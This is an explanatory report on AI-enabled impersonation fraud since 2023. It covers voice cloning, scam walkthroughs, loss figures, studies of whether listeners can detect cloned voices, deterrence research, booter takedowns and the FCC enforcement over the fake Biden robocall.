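# Punishment and prevention of AI-enabled impersonation: what has worked since 2023

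## What is AI-enabled impersonation, and where can it be stopped?

AI-enabled impersonation means posing as a real person or organisation with the help of AI-generated voice, image, video or text. Most offenders want money. They call a parent in a child's voice, for example, or write to an accounts clerk posing as the chief executive. Some have political aims. In January 2024, a political consultant had New Hampshire voters sent a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Callers ran similar deceptions for years without AI, such as the "grandparent scam", in which the caller claims to be a grandchild who is in trouble and needs cash. With AI, the caller no longer has to be a good mimic or hope that a bad phone line will hide a poor imitation.

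Governments and companies respond in two ways. Enforcement after the fact means the fines, prosecutions, lawsuits and account bans that follow a deception. It works partly through deterrence, which is when people refrain from an offence because they expect to be caught and punished. Prevention makes a deception harder to carry out or stops it before it harms the victim.

### How voice cloning works

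A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, produced from a recording of that person. It is generated by a text-to-speech model, which turns typed words into audio. Developers train the model on recordings of many speakers, so it already reproduces the general patterns of human speech. The new recording only has to supply what is distinctive about one speaker, which according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) includes tone, accent, cadence, inflection and even breathing. The user can then type any sentence, and the model generates it in that voice. Some tools also allow fine-tuning, which adjusts the model on the target's recordings. This requires more audio but gives a closer likeness.

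A few minutes of recorded speech is ample to clone a voice today, and anyone who posts videos of themselves has probably published that much. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used about four minutes per speaker with the instant-cloning service of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice company. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same service to clone 220 people from their recorded answers to two prompts each. The lowest figure in circulation is three seconds, from McAfee, which reported an 85% match to the original speaker from a clip of that length (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). McAfee sells security software, and a match score does not measure whether a relative would believe the clone.

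Offenders use AI in the same way on video calls and in written messages. Face-swapping software puts another person's face over the offender's during a call. Chatbots draft emails in the style of a named executive, and in investment scams they keep up thousands of conversations, each worded differently, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

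### One call, step by step

One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, took a call from a man who said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Arshad's account begins with the call, so the first three steps below are based on how such scams usually unfold. The evidence that the voice was cloned is that Del Mastro recognized it as her daughter's.

1. Choosing the victim. The offender needs someone with money, a relative that person would pay for, and a phone number. Social media profiles and leaked personal data supply all of these. Limits on the exposure and sale of personal data could intervene here, as could public warnings that make the script familiar in advance.

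2. Getting a voice sample. Scammers lift it from videos on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. Private accounts make this harder, but they are no use to people whose work puts their voice in public. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, collected at least an hour of clean speech for each of four newsreaders from YouTube alone.

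3. Making the clone. The main measure is a consent check, a step by which a cloning service tries to confirm that the speaker agreed. In March 2025 the US organisation Consumer Reports assessed six services. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice, while Descript and Resemble AI had done more to hinder cloning without consent. A service can also hide a watermark in the audio, a signal that software can detect. Neither measure binds an offender who runs free software on a private computer.

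4. Reaching the victim. Phone companies can digitally sign the caller's number, so that the receiving company can verify it, and they can block suspicious calls. Signing is a remedy for caller ID spoofing, which makes a call show a number other than the one it comes from. The call to Del Mastro came from an unknown number and did not depend on a familiar one, so blocking had more to offer here than signing. Offenders need not even hold a conversation: Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, describes a Florida case in which they left a voicemail in the cloned voice and used the officer's picture as well.

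5. Persuading. Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter crying, apologising and saying that she loved her. Then the voice cut off and the man took over, ordering her not to speak, to get dressed and to leave the house. The clone had to convince her only briefly, and his orders kept her from checking with anyone. A code word agreed within the family could intervene at this point. So could a call to the daughter's own phone, or software that flags synthetic speech.

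6. Collecting the money. Over five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, perhaps because smaller transfers attract fewer questions. Banks and money-transfer companies can delay, query or refuse an unusual payment. A law that makes them refund victims gives them a reason to do so.

7. Moving it on. Offenders pass the proceeds through further accounts, often abroad or in cryptocurrency, until no bank can retrieve them. A quick freeze can interrupt this, and so can the prosecution of those who lend their accounts. Martinez police are investigating, but Del Mastro does not expect to see the money again.

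Families control little beyond the second and fifth steps, and the rest depend on cloning services, phone companies, banks and the police. Some steps are easier to get around than others. An offender turned away by one cloning service can try another, but stolen money must still pass through an account or a cash counter.

### Measures that punish and prevent at once

Enforcement and prevention overlap in practice. When a cloning service bans an account, it punishes one deception and also takes the tool away, at least until the offender opens an account elsewhere. Fining a phone company for carrying fraudulent calls may lead it to check its customers better.

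Freezing a transfer is the clearest example of a measure that combines response and prevention. The victim has already believed the story and sent the money by the time anyone requests a freeze, but the freeze prevents the loss if the bank acts before the offender withdraws the funds. An FBI team makes these requests to banks. In 2025 it opened 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and secured freezes on $679 million, or 58%. That rate covers only the cases the team took up, out of about a million complaints that year, and the average sum at stake was close to $300,000. It is therefore weak evidence of how likely a parent who wired $5,400 is to get a freeze.

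One of these freezes also protected a later victim. In March 2025 the team asked banks to freeze an account to which an elderly house buyer in Missouri had sent more than $1.3 million after receiving an email that falsely claimed to come from the title company. The following month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account after a similar deception. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment with the sending bank, which recalled it. Speed mattered more here than the type of measure, as it does for most measures at the last two steps.

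### What victims lose, and how much of it involves AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects reports of "imposter scams", in which someone poses as a relative, a business or an official. The FTC (2026) received more than a million such reports in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Almost $1 billion went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government. These totals do not separate cases that involved AI, and AI is not needed to explain all of the growth. In a consumer notice, the FTC (2026) attributes a 40% rise in government-imposter reports partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

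The FBI has a label for any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, though its tables for older victims show no figures for the label before 2025. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints. The count misses victims who never suspected a clone, as the FBI acknowledges for investment scams. It would also include a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme even if the offender used no AI.

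Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and these include fake celebrity endorsements and chatbot conversations as well as cloned voices. Business email compromise, in which offenders pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, adds $30 million, about 1% of all losses to that crime. AI-labelled government impersonation accounts for $7 million. Victims of "distress" scams, the type that caught Del Mastro, claimed a little over $5 million. Scams that clone a relative's voice are therefore a small part of officially recorded American fraud. Their true share is probably larger, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

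Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimate from a survey that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the losses from all fraud that consumers reported to the FTC. In the survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, though that share also depends on whether victims noticed the AI.

The firmest official figure from outside the United States is for a single case. Hong Kong police say a finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 2024 after a video call. The worker had at first suspected a fraudulent email, but then saw what appeared to be the chief financial officer and colleagues on the call, all of them fakes. The evidence of AI use is strong because police examined this one case closely, but a single case does not show how common such fraud is. Cole reports a larger sum in February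 2026, when a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner.

All these totals change with people's willingness to report as well as with crime, so they are poor evidence of deterrence. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to government impersonation reported to the FTC rose by about 17%, while those reported to the FBI rose by 97%.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

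Whether a voice clone persuades a victim depends partly on whether the victim can hear that it is fake, and psychologists have tested this repeatedly. In the largest recent experiment on commercial clones, Barrington and colleagues tested 604 listeners. Half of them heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without any hint that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" in 83% of pairs. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same person" every time. The other half knew that some clips were artificial and had to say which. They mistook 39% of the clones for real people and 33% of the real people for clones.

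Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were even worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. In two experiments with 50 listeners each, people labelled clones as human 58% and 70% of the time, against 62% and 72% for genuine recordings, a gap too small to be useful in practice. They labelled AI voices that weren't copies of a particular person as human far less often, about 40% of the time. The team had removed flawed clips and cleaned up all the recordings, which an offender can do for a voicemail but hardly in a live conversation.

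Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, then played the same recordings to 172 listeners aged 18 to 30, who did perform better than chance. These listeners had first heard labelled examples and practised with feedback, which may account for the difference. Their confidence in judging voices did not track their accuracy. The clones date from 2024, so the experiment tested listeners on the output of cloning tools that were already two years old.

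Earlier studies look more reassuring. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites two, with 529 and more than 1,200 listeners, and both found 73% accuracy. But Barrington and colleagues say those studies did not use the best commercial tools of their time. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed twelve studies and reported accuracy between 60% and 80% for five of them and well below that range for some of the others.

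Nearly all of this work uses strangers' voices, whereas a parent knows the voice being imitated. The review by Gohsen and colleagues includes one study that cloned the voice of a university professor whom the 102 participants knew. They recognised the clone as a clone in only 37% of cases. The study used a single speaker, and parents know their child's voice better than participants would know a professor's, but the result gives no support to the idea that relatives would hear the difference.

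The setting of a scam call does not seem to put people on their guard. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote openings for fraudulent bank, tax and prize calls and had both people and stock AI voices read them. The 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The exact figure means little with so few listeners and only four voices. The reasons listeners gave are more useful. They said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotional tone, which the AI clips also contained.

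In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn to recognise cloned voices. They played 30 Mandarin speakers about twelve minutes of voices labelled "human" or "AI". The clones were made with GPT-SoVITS, a free tool that runs on modest hardware. After training, the listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech began to differ, but the listeners were barely better at telling them apart. Longer training might do more, but a short public course in spotting fakes by ear is unlikely to protect many people.

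Automatic detectors also have weaknesses. For a family, a check that doesn't depend on judging the voice is more dependable, such as a code word or a call to the relative's usual number. Del Mastro's daughter was at work the whole time, but Del Mastro did not call her until five hours had passed, when she could not find her at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her.

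## How can we tell whether a measure deters?

Nobody can directly count the people a measure has deterred, and reported losses are a poor substitute. Researchers therefore model the choice an offender faces and look for crimes with records good enough to show whether offending fell after the police acted.

### When does an offence pay?

The usual starting point is the economic model in Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treats an offence as a choice like any other, without a special theory of the criminal mind. In its simplest form, an offence is worthwhile to the offender when *G* > *p* × *f*, where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of punishment, and *f* is the cost of the punishment to the offender, with prison time converted into money. Becker used utility rather than money, which allows for people who like or dislike risk. A government can raise *p* by spending more on police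 and courts, and *f* by setting heavier penalties.

Suppose a regulator imposes fines of $6 million, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did over the fake Biden call, but collects only once in a thousand cases. The expected fine per offence is 0.001 × $6,000,000, or $6,000. A caller who takes $5,400 from a victim, as one did from Deborah Del Mastro, would lose $600 on average, while one who takes $10,000 would gain $4,000.

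For most offenders $6,000 is an overestimate, because they can lose only as much as they can pay. Someone with $20,000 to lose faces an expected cost of $20, even with a $60 million fine. The chance of punishment is also smaller than it looks. *Deterrence*, a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes it as a chain of probabilities from arrest to prosecution, conviction and sanction. If police identify 5% of offenders, prosecutors charge 40% of those, courts convict half of those charged and the state collects from a tenth of those convicted, the chance that an offender pays is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

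The same arithmetic also applies to prevention, which lowers the share of attempts that succeed or makes each attempt more expensive. Suppose each call costs the offender $2 and one call in 200 brings in $5,400. The average call then earns $27. If banks stopped nine in ten of these payments, the average call would still earn $2.70, so the offender would keep calling, but victims would lose 90% less. Prevention can therefore reduce losses without deterring anyone, at least where attempts are cheap.

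### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Studies of real offenders suggest that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, as Nagin concludes. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment.

Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the threat of a short jail term strongly encouraged people to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, which punishes a third serious offence with 25 years or more in prison, lowered arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, harsher federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which they are tried as adults found no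 convincing drop in offending, even though the young men in one study knew their risk of jail had risen. Introducing a short penalty where there was none seems to deter more than lengthening an already long one.

The evidence on certainty comes mostly from policing. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin attributes most of such effects to officers being visible to would-be offenders, and doubts that better investigation afterwards raises the risk of arrest much. Action against impersonators may therefore deter less, because it consists largely of investigation after the event. Similarly, when the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed less.

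How strong is this evidence? The finding that very long sentences add little is well supported, and so is the finding that visible policing reduces street crime. Beyond that, caution is in order:

- Durlauf and Nagin call their own recommendation to move money from prisons to policing tentative. Dolling, Entorf and colleagues (2009), in *Is Deterrence Effective?*, reviewed 700 studies and found that the results depended partly on the research method.
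- Most studies test certainty alone, a weakness that Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) stresses. Every punishment also has some severity and some speed, and a heavy penalty may deter only where the chance of receiving it is already high.
- The importance of speed is unsettled. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity, while Nagin regards its effect as ambiguous even in theory. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* pooled 24 evaluations of schemes built on swift and certain sanctions, and found only a small reduction in reoffending.
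- Programmes that warn known offenders in person do better. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* found 23% less crime in treated groups across 50 controlled evaluations. Police can use this method only if they know whom to warn.

The certainty finding may not carry over in full for another reason. Nagin explains it partly by the informal consequences of arrest, such as losing a job or the disapproval of family and friends. A caller whose own police take no interest, and whose neighbours never hear of the case, faces none of these. And according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Department of Justice's research agency, criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. The people an unusually large fine is meant to deter may never hear of it.

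### Liability after harm or rules before it?

Punishment is only one way to control a risk. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for harm afterward with setting safety rules beforehand, and identifies four conditions that determine which is better. The paper is about accidents, but the comparison also applies to fraud. Nobody can issue safety rules to a fraudster, so regulation here means rules for the companies whose services the fraudster uses. If a caller in one country clones a voice on a service based in a second and persuades a parent in a third to send money, the rules would apply to companies such as the voice-cloning service.

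Liability works best when those who create a risk understand it better than any public authority does. The caller understands it, but each company knows only part of it: the cloning service has the uploaded recording and the typed script, the phone company has the calling pattern, and the bank has the payment. A regulator can collect cases from all three and find what they have in common, but it knows less than the bank about which payments are unusual for a given customer. This favours rules that require a result and let the company choose the method.

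A judgment larger than a person's assets also deters no more than one equal to them, and the caller has probably spent or moved the money. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment "judgment-proof". Large banks and phone companies can pay, but a small cloning start-up or a small phone company set up to carry dubious traffic may be as judgment-proof as the caller.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability as a deterrent even more. The victim does not know the caller's name, the number may be false, and the police need help from at least one foreign force. The victim also cannot easily sue the cloning service, because a recording of the call, if there is one, seldom reveals which tool produced the voice. The bank is easy to find, but it can argue in court that the customer ordered the payment.

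Liability usually costs less to administer than safety rules, because courts only have to act when harm occurs, whereas safety rules burden every call and payment, nearly all of them honest. But a lawsuit over a $5,400 loss spread across three countries would cost more than the loss itself. Automatic checks are cheap enough to be a reasonable alternative, but a phone call from bank staff before every transfer would not be.

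Lawsuits and fines against the caller therefore look weak on every condition except knowledge. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that regulation alone also falls short, because the regulator lacks perfect information, and that combining it with liability is generally better. One way to combine them is to place liability on a company that can pay and cannot hide, for example by making banks refund victims.

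### What happened when police closed attack-for-hire services

Some of the best evidence on how police action affects online crime comes from "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Like voice-cloning services, booters are cheap, require no skill, operate across borders and have competitors that customers can switch to.

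Their attacks are much easier to count than frauds. In a common type, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers, forging the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send far larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy servers that log these requests, so they can record an attack whether or not the victim complains.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used an interrupted time series design. They fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasons and the general growth in attacks. They then looked for periods when counts fell below the model's prediction and checked whether these followed police action. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced the arrest of three operators. The coefficient for that operation was −0.393. A coefficient *β* multiplies the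 expected number of attacks by e to the power *β*, which here is about 0.68, so there were 32% fewer attacks than expected. The table compares this operation with others.

| Action | Study | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | Collier and colleagues | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | Collier and colleagues | 21% | 3 weeks |
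| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | Collier and colleagues | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The same operation | Kopp and colleagues | No significant fall in attacks reaching victims | – |
| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | Vu and colleagues | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Vu and colleagues | No clear effect | – |

The two studies of the 2018 operation disagree. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers. At the exchange, requests to one type of abused server fell to about a quarter of their earlier level, but neither the traffic from abused servers to victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's team missed part of the effect because it had only four months of data and so could not adjust for seasonal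 changes. Kopp and colleagues point out that the abused servers stayed online for others to use. One seized booter returned under a new address and was among the million most visited websites within three days.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the larger operation of December 2022 with four separate sets of attack data. Of the 48 booters that lost their addresses, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The revived sites got 80–90% fewer visits than before, so the seizures did hurt these businesses. Total attacks fell by 20–40% but then recovered, mostly because smaller new booters set up. Vu and colleagues treat that drop as an upper bound on the operation's effect, because attacks also fell significantly in two of the four datasets at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. After the seizures of May 2023, all 11 booters returned.

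Court cases reduced attacks less than takedowns did. Collier and colleagues found that news of sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. A cheap warning campaign appears to have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses had been growing steadily and stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Attacks on British addresses began growing again a few months after the adverts ended.

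Collier and colleagues do not read this as deterrence in Becker's sense, because the adverts corrected many young customers' belief that using a booter was harmless and practically legal. Someone who imitates a kidnapped daughter already knows that it is harmful and illegal, so warnings to offenders will probably achieve less against voice-clone fraud. The takedowns are a better guide because they affected supply, and voice-cloning tools also have suppliers. But booter customers were mostly unskilled and went elsewhere only if it was easy, whereas a fraudster who earns thousands of dollars from a success has more reason to persist.

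In an older measure against booters, PayPal closed their accounts. Only 11% of the customers who had paid one large booter through PayPal then switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite, though the booter probably remained profitable.

### Why fraud is harder to measure

The booter studies depended on several years of weekly counts that did not rely on victims. No comparable counts exist for AI-enabled impersonation, which causes four problems.

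Many victims never report fraud. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds in a year and 10% of victims report them, making 100 reports. The next year, a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 15% while a new measure cuts fraud by a third. There are again about 100 reports, so the measure appears to have done nothing. Population surveys help, but they also miss people who never realised they were deceived.

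Complaint records often do not show whether the offender used AI, and the FBI appears to have started labeling such cases too recently to provide a baseline for a measure introduced in 2023 or 2024. Evaluators can count all impersonation fraud instead, but a real effect on voice-clone fraud might be too small to detect in the much larger total.

Governments also tend to introduce several measures together. The 2022 operation against booters combined seizures with arrests, search adverts and fake booter sites run by the British police, and Vu and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. The best remedy is a comparison group. The evidence for the British adverts is persuasive because they ran in one country while attacks in a similar one continued to grow. Laws that start on different dates in different countries allow the same kind of comparison, if the countries count fraud in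 roughly the same way.

Finally, offenders switch to another tool, channel or country when one closes, which is called displacement. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized booter addresses tried more than one of them. A phone company that blocks more calls may record less fraud on its own network while the callers turn to messaging apps. Displacement also distorts comparisons between countries. If ten frauds move from Britain to the United States, the gap between the two changes by twenty, although the total is the same. Collier and colleagues thought this unlikely in the case of the adverts, because attacks on Britain were only about 16% as numerous as those on the United States, too few to have driven American growth.

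But displacement is seldom complete. Nagin reports that police patrols at high-crime spots did not materially shift crime to nearby streets, and that some neighbouring areas improved. Moving takes offenders time and sometimes loses them customers, as the operators of revived booters found.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims that a measure "works" can rest on very different kinds of evidence. They can be ranked from weakest to strongest:

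1. Penalties announced. A regulator has imposed a fine, or a prosecutor has brought charges. This proves that the authorities can identify some offenders.
2. Penalties paid. The offender has handed over the money or served the sentence. The punishment has now cost somebody something, though other offenders may not have noticed.
3. Attempts reduced. Fewer people try the deception, counting every channel to which they could have moved. Most of the booter studies provide evidence of this kind, for periods of three to thirteen weeks.
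4. Losses reduced. Victims lose less in total than they would have lost without the measure.

Preventive measures such as call blocking do not punish fraudsters, so the evidence for them begins with attempts or losses. If attempts fall while the same share succeed, the measure is deterring offenders. If attempts hold steady but losses fall, it is stopping frauds that offenders still think worth trying. Attempts can also fall without reducing losses if offenders make fewer calls but target richer victims.

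Where nobody has counted attempts or losses, a measure's effect is unknown, which is different from saying that it has failed.

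## Did punishment work in the fake Biden robocall case?

The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 is a useful test of enforcement after the fact because investigators identified the people and companies behind it within weeks, and enough time has passed to see who paid what. A federal agency, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs pursued the organiser and the companies that carried his message.

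### Who ordered, made and carried the calls

The organiser, Steve Kramer, was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had recently worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign had no part in the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which imposed Kramer's fine, gives the fullest account of the case. FCC staff compiled that account from subpoenaed emails and an interview with Kramer.

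On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked a company called Voice Broadcasting to send out a robocall that Sunday evening. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician sent back two recordings at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid him $150. The script included "malarkey", which Kramer called Biden's signature catchphrase, and told voters to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

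The magician made the recordings on ElevenLabs' website, and Pindrop, a voice-security company, also traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs suspended the user's account, as Bloomberg reported that week, but by then the primary was over.

Kramer chose to have the calls display a mobile number that Fortune (2024) reported belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was helping to run a campaign for voters to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot. Kramer had found her in federal campaign-finance filings. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state, and that he expected her phone to be swamped. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on the Sunday, the last at 7:12 p.m., using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Sullivan got her first call from a puzzled voter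 at about 6:17 p.m. and spent the next two days trying to correct the message.

Lingo Telecom was the first phone company to carry at least some of the calls. It signed them with an A-level attestation, the highest rating of a caller's right to use the number shown. Lingo had not checked whether Life's customers had any right to use Sullivan's number, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Baker Botts. The wrong rating made other phone companies less likely to notice the spoofing.

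### How investigators found the organiser

Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The phone industry's traceback group, which follows suspect calls back through each company that carried them, had identified Lingo by 31 January. Lingo named Life. On 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life said in response to a subpoena that Voice Broadcasting had made the calls for Kramer.

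Kramer did not expect to be caught. He had told the magician that the calls were untraceable because he had spoofed the number, and when the first news stories appeared he texted the magician a link with the word "shhhhhhh". He stayed silent until the magician told NBC News about the job on 23 February, and accepted responsibility three days later. A heavier fine would hardly have deterred him, but knowing how quickly investigators can trace a call between American phone companies might have.

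### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

The FCC proposed the $6 million fine in May 2024. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice but offered no defence, and in September the agency imposed the full amount. Staff had checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each displayed Sullivan's number. The FCC fined Kramer $2,000 for each of those 3,000 calls, double its usual $1,000 rate for mass spoofing, because he had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm.

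The legal maximum was $14,067 a call, or about $42 million for the calls that staff had checked. The FCC has reasoned in earlier cases that a rate above $1,000 a call would be unlikely to deter any better. That fits the research on the severity of punishment, though the agency had no evidence of its own that $1,000 a call deters anyone. The FCC had already fined Kenneth Moser $10 million in 2020 and John Burkman and Alexander Wohl $5 million in 2023 over political robocalls, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, but neither fine stopped Kramer.

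The FCC fined Kramer for caller ID spoofing. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, regardless of what the caller says. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of that intent and a reason for a larger penalty. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the agency could not have fined him under this law, even with the cloned voice.

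### When is an AI voice illegal on the phone?

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US robocall law. The Act prohibits most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general can also sue. A call in a cloned voice is still lawful under the Act if the recipient has consented.

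The Supreme Court has since reduced the weight of such rulings. Many lower courts had considered themselves bound in private lawsuits by the FCC's reading of the Act. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, decided six to three in June 2025, concerned faxed advertisements, which the same Act restricts. The Court held that trial courts must interpret the Act for themselves, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. A judge can therefore decide that the FCC was wrong about AI voices.

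This changes little for a call like Kramer's, because the message was also prerecorded, and that alone brings it under the Act. The ruling matters more for AI systems that converse live, with no recording, but a defendant would still have to persuade a judge that synthetic speech is not artificial.

The FCC may narrow the law's reach. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The group argues that this would help campaigns reach more voters, in more languages. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. The spoofing law and some laws against deceiving voters would still apply. The request was pending as of 20 October,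 two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

### When does an FCC fine become payable?

An FCC fine is not a debt in the way that a court fine is. It becomes one only at the end of a long procedure:

1. Notice. The FCC sends a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the alleged violations and proposes an amount. It cannot later impose more than that.
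2. Reply. The recipient may contest the notice in writing.
3. Forfeiture order. The FCC decides whether the recipient is liable and fixes the amount.
4. Payment or refusal. The recipient can pay and ask a federal appeals court, which sits without a jury, to review the order. The alternative is to do nothing.
5. Lawsuit. If the recipient does not pay, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue and may choose not to.
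6. Trial. The government must prove the violation from scratch, before a jury if the defendant wants one. Only a judgment at this stage compels payment.

AT&T and Verizon challenged this procedure after the FCC fined them about $57 million and $47 million, respectively, over their handling of customers' location data. Both paid, then argued that the agency had punished them without the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in civil cases. On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the argument because a forfeiture order creates no obligation to pay. The sum accrues no interest, the recipient faces no penalty for ignoring the order, and the FCC may not hold nonpayment against the recipient in other proceedings.

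The FCC kept its power to issue fines because they are not binding. Kramer had told reporters that he would not pay, and he does not have to unless the Justice Department sues him and wins. The department has until September 2029 to sue, and no suit had been reported by early December 2026.

The government would have good evidence, since Kramer admitted choosing Sullivan's number on purpose. He could argue again that the primary did not count, but the spoofing law also covers intent to harm, and the FCC found that he meant to harm Sullivan. It is less clear that the department would think the case worth its time. Its lawyers have to weigh their resources and other priorities, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out, and they may doubt that Kramer has $6 million.

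The decision will probably encourage more people to refuse payment. Until now few phone companies had refused, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), partly because the FCC maintained that it could enforce a fine before any jury heard the case. Phone companies still have reason to stay on good terms with the FCC because it regulates them, but a political consultant or a fraudster needs nothing from it.

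The FCC had a poor record of collecting robocall fines long before this case. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the agency had imposed $208.4 million in such fines since 2015 and had collected $6,790. That count is old, and the Justice Department has since won at least one large case. In January 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed robocalls. It took until 2024 for a federal court in Montana to order him to pay the full amount, and the government then had to find assets from which to collect it.

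### What the phone companies accepted

Lingo had more to lose than Kramer. On 6 February 2024 the FCC ordered it to stop originating illegal robocalls and told all other American phone companies that they could refuse every call from its network if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. No phone company could survive such a block for long. Lingo said it had played no part in producing the calls and had complied with all regulations.

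In May the FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million for failing to verify the caller's number properly. They settled in August for $1 million in four instalments. The consent decree Lingo signed makes the sum a debt to the US Treasury, so the government does not have to prove the violation to a jury before collecting it. The decree also requires Lingo to check that customers and the companies that pass it calls are entitled to the numbers they display, and bars it from accepting cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls. For three years Lingo must send the FCC annual compliance reports and disclose any breach within 15 days.

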